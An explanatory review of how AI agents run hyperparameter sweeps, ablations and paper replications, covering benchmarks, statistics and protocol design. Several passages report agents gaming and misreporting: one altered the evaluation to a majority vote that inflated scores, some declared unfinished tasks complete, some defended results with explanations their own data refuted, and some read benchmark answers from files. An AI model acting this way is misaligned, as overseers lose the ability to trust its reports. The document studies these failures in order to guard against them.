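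A pure agent loop leveled off near 0.956 bits per byte (lower is better) after 875 runs, while the combined system reached 0.934. In a separate comparison on the same type of GPU, the pure loop leveled off at 0.977 after about 255 runs. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of their system, it did worse if it could not add settings or if it picked candidates by predicted score alone, ignoring uncertainty. It did better with more candidates to choose from, and the largest version scored 64 candidates before each training run. Some of the advantage therefore comes from using more language-model computation per experiment.

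It isn't clear how much of the 0.022 gap in Yu and colleagues' result would remain if they repeated the searches. In *ALPHALAB*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the experimental phase of an agent system five times from identical inputs on a similar language-model task. The best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, a spread of 0.056, more than twice the gap. The model, dataset and time limit were different, so the spread may not apply to Yu and colleagues' experiment, but one search per method is weak evidence when searches can vary that much.

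The general conclusion has better support than the exact size of the gap. A hybrid also performed best in the three-seed comparison by Ferreira and colleagues. The hybrid matched TPE even with a language model of only 0.8 billion parameters, which was far too weak to improve the training code by itself.

### How well models choose experiments

A search can also improve because the agent picks more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of compute on one H100 GPU. The eight tasks are private and include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task is the baseline.

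The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 GPU hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration, so recent models have mainly become faster at reaching a given score.

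Older models often got one solution working and then just swept its hyperparameters. Newer ones more often combine or modify published techniques. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a gain was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment and later dismissed any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. A protocol can make up for this by reserving the first few runs to repeat the unchanged baseline with different seeds.

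The results apply most directly to work with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Most sweeps have a clear score, so this limitation matters less for them than for research in general.

### Predicting results without running them

An agent would not have to run an experiment if it could predict the result. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected and tested 288 ideas for changing solutions to eight machine learning competitions. They then gave five models the original code, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score.

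Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions shared about half their variance with the outcomes (R² = 0.49). Bansal and colleagues estimate that an agent that ran only the idea it predicted would do best would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes. Even Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual improvement was two. The 82% may also somewhat overstate accuracy in a real search, because half the ideas were deliberate attempts to lower the score.

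Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from their benchmark, but also let the models see earlier results from the same search. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess that the score would stay the same and the limit imposed by random variation.

Choosing the best of many candidates is harder than comparing two. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested older models on 18,438 pairs of solutions. The better model picked the winner 61.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given longer lists, it put the best solution first only 31% of the time. Even so, an agent that used such predictions to discard weak candidates before training converged six times as fast as one that ran everything.

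This kind of filtering hides part of the search because discarded ideas are never scored. A model that underestimates large effects may discard ideas that would have produced surprisingly good results. The protocol can require the agent to log the ideas it rejects and run a random sample of them.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Most of these studies used short runs on public data, but *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week campaign of more than 220 experiments for Amazon's book recommendations. Of its two projects, the one that used more computation placed books in an abstract space so that those bought by the same customers were close together. Each experiment in that project took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The score was the share of cases in which a book's six nearest neighbors included the customer's next purchase.

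| Who or what did the tuning | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers, with four engineer-weeks of work | 3.79% |
| Agent that could change settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| Agent that could rewrite the training script | 4.17% |
| Same, plus an agent that repairs code before each run | 5.48% |
| Same, plus an agent that suggests a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% |

An agent that could change only settings and architecture roughly matched the engineers. The large gains came after Chandran and colleagues allowed it to rewrite code and added other agents. They did not test these changes separately, and each stage could build on what earlier ones had found, so the table doesn't show how much each agent contributed. The 6.90% is the best result from 11 purchase dates, and the average was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score.

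Agents in the campaign also wasted experiments. In the cheaper project, which sorted books into nested clusters, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions stated that this caused overfitting and should not be tested again. In one run, 11 of 30 experiments failed because scoring exceeded a ten-minute limit, and the agent kept going until a human intervened. In another, the agent spent five experiments in a row on changes that moved the score by no more than 0.008. Chandran and colleagues count about 65% of this project's experiments as productive.

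Ordinary code can prevent some of this waste by checking each proposal against the log, blocking repeats, and stopping a run after several identical failures. Chandran and colleagues also observed that the agent treated a 15-hour run as no more consequential than a 30-minute one. A budget in GPU hours instead of runs would at least deduct more for the longer run.

### A good configuration and a winning method

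A researcher can check a configuration by retraining it with new seeds and scoring it on data the search never used. Chandran and colleagues did part of this when they scored their best model on 11 dates. If the configuration still performs well, it hardly matters how the agent found it or how many runs the agent wasted.

A comparison between methods is different, because the search is part of the measurement. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, turned earlier complaints about uneven tuning into a formal argument. As an example, they repeated a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while Adam adapts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. When they tuned the learning rate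 and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD performed better than Adam. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam, the difference disappeared.

Adam's formula suggests why. Its step for each weight is proportional to

m / (√v + ε)

where m is an average of recent gradients and v an average of their squares. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum (a version that averages recent gradients). A wide enough search over ε therefore includes something close to SGD, and a well-tuned Adam can hardly lose by much.

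Statistical tests did not protect against the error. Extra seeds make each method's score more precise, but they can't reveal that the search left out an important setting. Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that may choose any permitted search ranges and seeds within a time limit. A researcher can avoid being deceived by drawing a conclusion only if the demon could not have produced the opposite one. Another search under the same limits would then not contradict the conclusion, though it could still be false. An agent told to show that a new method works, and free to choose the search ranges, has much of the demon's power even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

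### How the winner can change with the budget

Even with sensible ranges, the better method may depend on how many configurations the researcher can afford. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore proposed reporting the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials. Let F(v) be the share of trials that scored v or less, and G(v) the share that scored less than v. The chance that n random trials all score v or less is F(v)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all score less than v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. The expected best score is then

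E[best of n] = Σ v × (F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over all the different scores.

Suppose a researcher tries 50 random configurations of each of two methods. Half of method A's runs reach 92% accuracy and half reach 93%. Four fifths of method B's runs reach 90%, and one fifth reach 94%. With seven trials, the chance that B gets nothing better than 90% is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. Its expected best score is therefore 0.21 × 90 + 0.79 × 94 = 93.16%.

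| Trials per method | Method A, expected best | Method B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.50% | 90.80% |
| 3 | 92.88% | 91.95% |
| 6 | 92.98% | 92.95% |
| 7 | 92.99% | 93.16% |
| 20 | 93.00% | 93.95% |

Method A is ahead for budgets of up to six trials, and method B is ahead from seven. A researcher who reported only one budget could truthfully name either method as the winner. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they compared a simple logistic regression with a neural network for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network was better after that.

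The formula assumes independent trials, as in random search. An agent's tenth run depends on the first nine, so reshuffling its log can't show what a shorter search would have achieved. One alternative is to repeat the whole agent search several times for each method and average the best scores at each budget, but this takes a lot of compute. Another, which takes less, is to let the agent propose the ranges, have a human approve them, and then run plain random search inside them for both methods.

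### What fair tuning did to optimizer claims

Research on optimizers shows how much uneven tuning can matter. Several new optimizers were claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard variant of Adam. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals with the same procedure for six combinations of model size and amount of data. They varied one setting at a time, kept the best value and continued until no change helped.

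No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Weak baselines explain many of the larger claimed speedups. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that several of the earlier papers had used made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. Muon led when data was limited, but two other optimizers overtook it when models trained on eight times the usual amount.

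Careful studies can still disagree. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from the same period ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, but Wen, Hall and colleagues found Muon clearly faster than one of those variants. Wen and Hall's group attributes most of the discrepancy to batch size, which was much smaller in the Semenov group's most thorough experiments. If that is right, the winner depended on a setting that each group had chosen to suit its hardware.

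An equal budget can mean equal numbers of configurations, equal data or equal training time, and the choice can change which optimizer does better. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models, giving each optimizer 23 candidate configurations and five matched seeds. With equal data, Muon had the lower test error in all 20 main comparisons. With equal training time, Muon was about 20% better on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on text. Muon's updates took up more than half the training time in this implementation, so faster code could change the equal-time result. When the search had access to only some of the candidates, Muon's expected result fell further short of its best available result than AdamW's did.

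### What the human has to fix

Before an agent compares two methods, the protocol should settle:

- which settings the agent tunes for each method, and over what ranges, including settings that people normally leave at their defaults
- what happens when the best value lies at the edge of a range (the simplest rule is to extend the range and search again, for either method)
- the tuning budget for each method, in configurations or GPU hours, with crashed runs counted
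- the search procedure, including any rule for stopping weak runs early
- whether the methods get equal data, equal training time or equal computation, and how much of it
- the model sizes, preferably more than one if the claim is supposed to hold for larger models
- the number of new seeds for the final comparison

The search ranges can differ between methods, since Lion and AdamW need different weight decay, but someone should be able to justify each range without having seen the results. The budget should also include earlier tuning. If the starting script already reflects weeks of work on one method, giving each method the same number of new runs will not make the comparison fair.

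A language model agent can give well-known optimizers an advantage in a sweep, because its training text contains many recipes for AdamW and perhaps none for an optimizer released last month. The agent's first guess for AdamW may already be close to the best value, while the new optimizer might need twenty runs to get that close. Random search within approved ranges removes most of this advantage, but not all of it if the agent proposed the ranges.

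The keep-or-revert loop in autoresearch doesn't meet these conditions, because it compares each new idea with a script that the agent has already tuned around earlier ideas. A new optimizer might score worse only because the learning rate still suits the old one. A separate comparison is practical when runs are short: with 23 configurations and five final seeds for each of two methods, it takes 56 runs per model size, or less than five hours at five minutes a run.

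## Ablations run by agents

If the image classifier reaches 94.4% with random flipping and 93.6% without it, the ablation shows that flipping adds 0.8 points for that classifier with those pictures and settings. Flipping might add nothing with ten times as many pictures.

A component's importance can differ even between two standard datasets. Sakana AI's research pipeline, The Agentic Scientist, ran ablations on error diffusion, a way of training networks without the usual exact error signals. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, who built the pipeline, report that widening the neurons' response curves was critical for recognizing handwritten digits, while centering the error signals within each batch was much more important on CIFAR-10 than on the digits.

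### Two components that do the same job

Suppose a researcher adds components A and B to a system and measures its accuracy in every combination:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 75 |
| With A | 75 | 75.5 |

When an agent removes just one of two components, the score falls from 75.5 to 75, whichever one it removes. The agent could easily report that neither component matters much, and a researcher who then deleted both would lose 5.5 points. The components are redundant, because each largely compensates for the loss of the other.

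All four scores together show the overlap. A adds 5 points when B is absent but only 0.5 when B is present. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the *interaction*, which here is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5. An interaction of zero means that the two contributions add up, and a positive one means that each component adds more when the other is present. For example, if the system scored 75 with both components and 70 otherwise, removing either one would lower the score by 5 points, and the two drops would add up to twice the total gain.

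Adding components one at a time has a similar problem, because the first one is credited with any gain that later ones could also have produced. In another project, The Agentic Scientist improved a method that stores a long document as small changes to a language model's weights. The model then had to recall one of several numbers hidden in the document. Selecting the weight changes to suit the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two further modifications raised it to 98.0%. Those two added 7.2 points on top of the first, but the sequence doesn't show how much they would have added without it.

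A *full factorial* design tests every combination of components. Each component can be on or off, so k components need 2^k conditions. Removing one component at a time needs only k + 1.

| Components | Full system and single removals | Same, plus every pair | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |

Removing components in pairs would expose the overlap between A and B, but it could miss three components that can all substitute for one another. An extra check that takes little compute is to remove all the seemingly unimportant components together. Jain and Linares did this with their spacecraft controller, and the error nearly doubled.

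Published tables often cover only some combinations of components. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates for a planning system with three components. The system reached 95% with only the component that retrieves past successes, 93% with only the other two, and 97% with all three. Removing retrieval lowers the success rate by only 4 points, although retrieval alone comes within 2 points of the full system. The retrieval-only result also depends partly on the other two components, because they helped collect the successes being retrieved. To measure what retrieval can do by itself, the team would have to rebuild that collection without them.

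### How many seeds each condition needs

A drop of 0.5 points could also be chance. The number of seeds needed to tell depends on σ, the standard deviation of the scores between seeds, and δ, the smallest effect the researcher wants to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of seeds per condition is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Running each condition n = 16σ²/δ² times, where σ is the standard deviation between runs, gives 80% power, meaning that if the true effect is δ, the experiment has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is σ√(2/n). A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², which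 rounds to 16σ²/δ².

If the scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the rule gives:

| Effect to detect | Seeds per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.25 points | 64 |
| 0.1 points | 400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of seeds needed. At the top of the table, the rule gives too few seeds because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs, so six seeds would be safer than four.

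A full factorial has more conditions than single removals but can take fewer runs. With five components and an effect of 0.5 points, single removals need 6 × 16 = 96 runs, while a full factorial with one seed per condition needs 32. Each component is present in 16 of those runs and absent from the other 16, so the comparison is about as precise as one with 16 seeds per condition. However, it measures the component's average effect over all combinations of the others. For A in the example above, that average is 2.75 points, while removing A from the full system causes a drop of 0.5. Estimating an interaction involves four averages instead of two, so it needs twice as many seeds per condition for an effect of the same size.

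Ranking components is harder than showing that they matter. *YouRA* (2026) describes an autonomous research agent and four ablations of it, each tested on 30 matched combinations of language model and task. Every removal significantly lowered the overall score, but the drops did not differ reliably from one another. This is expected when the drops are similar. If removing one component lowers the score by 0.5 points and removing another lowers it by 0.4, confirming their order takes about 25 times as many seeds as detecting the larger drop.

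*YouRA* also corrected for running several tests. Without a correction, an agent that tests ten useless components at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect, if the tests are independent.

Too few seeds can also make a useful component look useless. Lange and colleagues report an ablation of The Agentic Scientist itself, in which parallel workers could no longer see one another's findings. With three seeds per version, the final best scores did not differ significantly. Three seeds can reliably detect only effects of about three standard deviations, so this result leaves plenty of room for a real difference. (Sharing did seem to speed up the search.)

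A better way to report a null result is to say how large an effect the data can rule out. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tests files of background notes that coding agents read before working on a program. After 288 scored runs, it reports no measurable effect on correctness and roughly limits any effect to 10 to 15 percentage points. It also notes that tasks need to suit the agent under test, since a task the agent always or never solves can't show a difference.

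Single runs, such as the ablations of the automated weak-to-strong researcher, give no estimate of σ at all.

### Whether to retune after removing a component

After a component is removed, the other settings may no longer be right. A classifier without flipping trains on less varied images and might do better with shorter training. Suppose it scores 94.4% with flipping, 93.6% without it, and 94.1% without it after a new sweep. The researcher could correctly report either that removing flipping lowers accuracy by 0.8 points at the current settings, or that the best classifier found without flipping is 0.3 points worse.

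Keeping the hyperparameters fixed when a component is removed is the right choice for explaining why a particular system scores as it does. But those settings were chosen with the component in place, so the drop in score tends to overstate how much the next system would need it. Retuning after the removal gives a better estimate of that need, but it requires a sweep for every component, and the full system must get the same additional tuning budget for the comparison to be fair. A reasonable compromise is to retune only the settings most likely to depend on the component, in both versions.

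The instructions for The Agentic Scientist's ablation agent allow it to change only the declared component and forbid it to optimize the variant beyond making it valid, which in effect rules out retuning. I think this is a sensible default, because an agent that is free to retune can make the performance drop larger or smaller by putting less or more effort into it. The report should then claim only to measure the effect of the change without retuning, especially since a long search has already adapted the rest of the program to the component.

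Replacing a component tests a different claim from removing it. Removing a layer from a network also removes its weights and computation, so replacing it with a plain layer of the same size may be a fairer comparison. One ablation in *YouRA* replaced the agent's permanent record of hypotheses and evidence with a short summary at each stage. The resulting drop measures the record's advantage over a summary, which is probably smaller than its advantage over no memory.

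### Choosing what to remove

When an agent runs an ablation under a fixed protocol, code can enforce the evaluator, the number of seeds and the treatment of crashed runs, and it can limit which lines of a program the agent changes. But code can't check whether the agent has listed the right components to ablate or explained the result correctly.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) measures the planning step separately. In one task, a model reads 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations for each. A panel of language models then checks how many of the full paper's ablations the model proposed. In the other task, the model reads 350 conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations for each. The panel compares these with the ablations that reviewers had requested.

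The benchmark appeared in July 2025, but its best current score comes from a newer model, GPT-5.4, which found 45% of the target ablations on average. Models did no better when they worked as agents, with tools and several steps. Ten doctoral students tried the first task, on one paper each, and scored 0.66 on a measure that combines completeness and precision, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

Little of the gap seems to come from models losing points for good ideas that the original researchers didn't have. When Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals, 58 matched the paper and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable. The models found ablations that remove a component more easily than ones that modify it. Where a paper had replaced a core component with an alternative, they often suggested varying a hyperparameter. In an earlier study, *AbGen*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025)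 also found that models were worse than human experts at designing ablations, and warned that automatic graders disagreed considerably with human ones. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, so current ones may well do better.

Agents can do well at a narrower version of the task, in which they have a list of components and must find the most important ones. Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, built an agent for models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. It chooses the next ablation by a rule that balances two aims, favoring kinds of ablation that have had large effects so far and ones it has rarely tried:

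rating = average reward so far + β√(ln(T + 1)/n)

T is the number of experiments so far, n is the number that ran this kind of ablation, and β sets the weight on exploration. The reward is the size of the change in score minus a penalty for computing time.

Across three models with 36 components in total, the agent's top five for each model matched the experts' in 14 of 15 places (93%). When the agent chose ablations at random, it got 8 right, not much better than the six or seven expected from guessing. This is good evidence for the selection rule, though it rests on only 15 answers. The experts ranked the components after seeing ablation results, so the test measures agreement with people who had read similar evidence.

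How an ablation study defines an important component can matter more than how it searches for one. Xia and colleagues call a component critical if removing it changes the main metric by at least 5%. For one model, removing a network that encodes the genetic changes raised the squared error by 90%, but lowered the correlation between predictions and measurements by only 0.012, from 0.9875. Correlation is the main metric in the settings, so the component would not count as critical. A human should therefore fix the metric and the threshold in advance, and base the threshold on the variation between seeds. A human can also write the first list of components in a few minutes and let the agent add to it.

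### Taking the component out

Once it has a list of ablations, the agent has to edit the code for each one without changing anything else. Xia and colleagues' agent makes each change in a separate copy that starts from the same version of the program. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a simpler precaution, in which the agent writes ablations to new files so that it can't overwrite the original method.

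Xia and colleagues' agent completed 92% of its ablation tasks. Human experts, given two hours per task and at most five debugging attempts, completed 80%. Two general-purpose agents running on the much older GPT-4o completed 46% and 42%, and often declared a task finished while errors remained. A task counted as completed if it ran without manual intervention, so these rates don't measure how often the agent removed the right component.

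If removing a component makes the program crash, the agent may change something else to get it running again. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, list this kind of drift under pressure among six recurring failures in their attempts to automate research. A protocol can guard against it by storing the difference between the code before and after the removal and rejecting edits outside the declared component. This works well when the component sits in one place, but less well when its effects are spread through the program.

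Even a clean edit may not fully remove the component being ablated. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* tested how agents perform without the record of earlier experiments. Leaving the record out of their instructions would not have been enough, because in a normal run 57.9% of the shell commands that the researchers could analyze went to shared files containing the same information. The researchers therefore blocked those files too. The agents could still get some information about earlier successes from the current best program, which they needed in order to edit it.

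Depending on the component, the agent can check an ablation directly by counting the network's weights before and after, printing the value that the component used to change, or confirming that a blocked file is unreadable. If the score exactly matches the full system's with the same seed, the edit probably did nothing. Ordinary code should compare the scores, because agents can miss odd patterns in numbers. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a manuscript to review in which the fabricated results all ended in the same digits. Only one of 16 combinations of model and agent software noticed the pattern.

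### Running the variants

A protocol can control the running of experiments more tightly than any other part of the work. In The Agentic Scientist, ablations begin after the search has selected its best program. One agent compares that program with the starting version and proposes ablations, each with a hypothesis. Another rejects proposals that are irrelevant or infeasible, or that involve more than one change. A coding agent then builds each variant in its own workspace and scores it with the same evaluator used for the unmodified programs. It is not allowed to score the same variant twice, so it can't repeat a run until the score looks right. The human sets the number of seeds and the agent can't change it, but the human can choose just one.

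The shared evaluator doesn't help if the selected program bypasses it. Lange and colleagues describe runs meant to improve the training of a language model on mathematics. One coding agent changed the test procedure in two of its three runs, for example by taking a majority vote over several answers instead of scoring one. The automatic checks missed this, and people found it only in a manual audit. An ablation would have made the vote look like a valuable component, since removing it lowers the score.

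Failed runs can reverse a result. *It's Not the Size* (2026) reports that a small model's success rate rose from 83% to 91% after the removal of its verification stage. The model solved 20 of 24 tasks with the stage and 20 of 22 without it, because a run error left two tasks unscored. The paper attributes the reversal to the unscored tasks.

Bias in an ablation is harder to spot when the removed component's job is to prevent failures. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a research agent without its self-repair mechanism completed 6 of 10 topics instead of all 10, and those 6 were disproportionately easy. An average over the completed topics would make self-repair look less useful than it is. The protocol should specify in advance whether a crash counts as a failure, a missing value or a reason to run again, and should require the number of completed runs next to every average. *EvoCast* (2026),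 which describes agents that develop forecasting models, uses fixed rules to sort ablation outcomes into mechanisms to keep, candidates for replacement, uncertain cases and engineering failures. A crash caused by a coding error is therefore not counted as evidence that a component is essential.

Ablations can also become part of the search. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a critic agent reads the ablation results and decides whether to change the method, and the system then runs new ablations on the revised version. Deleting a harmful component is sensible, but the scores that led to the deletion have now been used to choose the method, so the gain needs confirmation with new seeds and, ideally, on a holdout.

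### Explaining the result

A well-run ablation shows that removing a component lowers the score, but not why. Agents tend to supply a reason anyway. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied such explanations in a physics simulation, where they could be checked. The agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of the light these particles produce in ice. In 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 by two older Gemini models combined, the agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted.

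Three of the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light than muons. They measured the share of light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration, which at 10 meters averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. But an electron event registers about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so a few late arrivals stretch its total duration and push most of the light into the first quarter. When Eulig used a fixed window of one nanosecond on the same data, the order reversed, with 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. At 25 meters, the agents' measure no longer separated the two particles.

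In another condition, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions. All five agents rejected it after looking at the data, but one then defended its choice of measure with claims that its own tables refuted. When the instructions named the right measure, all five agents computed it correctly and recognized where it became unreliable. So carrying out a specified analysis was much easier for them than explaining one they had chosen.

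Eulig's study is small, with one simulation and one person judging the explanations. It shows that the failure happens, but not how often it would happen with ablations or newer models. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a broader study that points in a similar direction. Researchers annotated 619 scientific reasoning tasks performed by agents. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks, and used contradictory evidence to change their output in only 26%.

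Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation by using it to predict the result in a setting that the agent did not use to support it. Suppose an agent reports that flipping pictures helps because the classifier has too few to learn from. Flipping should then help more with half the pictures and less with twice as many. The protocol can require the agent to write down this prediction before the additional runs, and a program can check the direction of the result. In Eulig's study, this check flagged four of the seven faulty explanations, and recomputing the correct measure flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after seeing the cases, so they may catch a smaller share of the faulty explanations in new cases. The checks can only rule explanations out, because a wrong explanation may still predict the right direction.

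## Replications run by agents

A replication is easy to grade when the agent reproduces the published number. If the agent gets a different number, it may have made a mistake, or the paper may be wrong or may have left out something the agent needed.

### Three kinds of replication

Researchers use the word for three jobs, which differ in how much the agent has to supply:

| Job | What the agent receives | What it must fill in | What counts as success |
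|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the released code | Code, data, usually a readme file | Missing packages, file paths, which script produces which number | The output matches the original program's |
| Rebuild the experiment from the paper | The paper and public data | The program, and every detail the paper omits | The result is close enough to the published one, or a grader finds the required parts |
| Test the claim with new data or a new analysis | The claim, often with the paper | The data or the design of the analysis | The evidence meets a criterion fixed in advance |

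For the flipping experiment, the agent could rerun the original program, write a new one from the paper's description, or try flipping on different photographs. If a bug in the original program inflated the accuracy, a rerun would reproduce the inflated number. A new program probably wouldn't have the same bug, but it would still use the same photographs. The agent would need different photographs to test whether flipping helps more generally.

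Agents have been tested least on replications that use new data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) contains 39 such tasks from the social and behavioral sciences. The agent has to extract the claim from the paper, find suitable new data and interpret the result. Graders can give partial credit at 3,128 checkpoints across the tasks.

A human should choose the target for sweeps, ablations and replications. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve agent runs on four papers. The agents split each paper into claims to check and matched all 158 recorded targets, but repeated runs split the same paper differently, so two runs that matched every target hadn't always checked the same ones.

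### Rerunning released code

CORE-Bench, from 2024, has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a readme file. It must install the software, run the program and answer questions about the output, including some that require reading a plot. The best agent at launch, which used GPT-4o, solved 19% of the hardest tasks (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*).

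By mid-2026, agents had nearly solved the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of strong agents and found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 15 of the 45 hardest tasks. Another 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that came with the code. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several other agents missed only one. Results depended heavily on the software around the model, with GPT-5.4 scoring 95% with one agent program and 51% with another.

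Alizadeh and colleagues found similar success in the social sciences with one agent. Claude Code correctly answered 93% of 221 questions about 54 papers, while Codex managed 62%. Claude Code answered every question correctly for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Codex often got stuck on missing packages or on file paths that existed only on the original researcher's computer.

Both benchmarks use papers whose code is known to run, except for ten tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues included because the necessary data or code was missing. The scores therefore show what agents can do with working materials, but are weak evidence of how often a randomly chosen paper would reproduce.

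### Rebuilding an experiment from the paper

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The papers' authors helped write a grading scheme with 8,316 items, and a language model grades the agent's work against it. Agents receive partial credit on each paper, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that an agent replicated 30% of the papers. In the initial tests, the best agent averaged 21%. On a subset that doctoral students also attempted, the best agent scored 27% and the students scored 41%.

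Scores published in 2026 are only slightly higher. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports 30.5% and 33.7% for AiScientist (a different system from The AI Scientist) with two models. The same models scored about 21% and 23% in simpler agent programs. In November 2026, *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues) reported 29.9% at an average cost of $7.91 per paper. AiScientist's two models, Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-5, were not the strongest available, so the leading models of late 2026 may well score higher.

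Liu and colleagues' system first turns the paper into a written specification, with each entry linked to its source in the paper. A human can then correct misreadings before the agent writes any code.

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for tasks that fall between rerunning a paper's code and rewriting all of it. They took the code of four papers and removed between one and five functions. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results deleted. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. With one function missing, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, it passed 9.6% of the time, and with five missing, most models hardly ever passed.

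Most of the drop from one function to two is what one would expect from needing two successes instead of one, since two independent attempts that each succeed 36.5% of the time would both succeed only 13% of the time. This is part of why long replications are hard, even if no single step is. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do much better.

LMR-Bench, also from 2025, applies a similar test to language model research. *NatureBench* (2026) groups it with Kim and colleagues' benchmark as a test of whether agents can recover reported experiments.

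Human researchers also struggle to replicate studies that use language models. In 2025 Florian Angermeir's team tried to replicate eighteen software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models. Only five had materials fit for the attempt, and the team couldn't fully reproduce any of the five.

### What happens with ordinary papers

For *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, without requiring released code. Before any agent started, they fixed a result to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget for each paper. One target is an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite images. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the runs from their logs and outputs.

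| What the original authors released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The 41% is far below the scores on CORE-Bench, even though both involve running released code. One reason is that Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the materials were available, but not that they worked. Another is that the agent had to work out which experiment would produce the target number. A third is that the study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably score higher.

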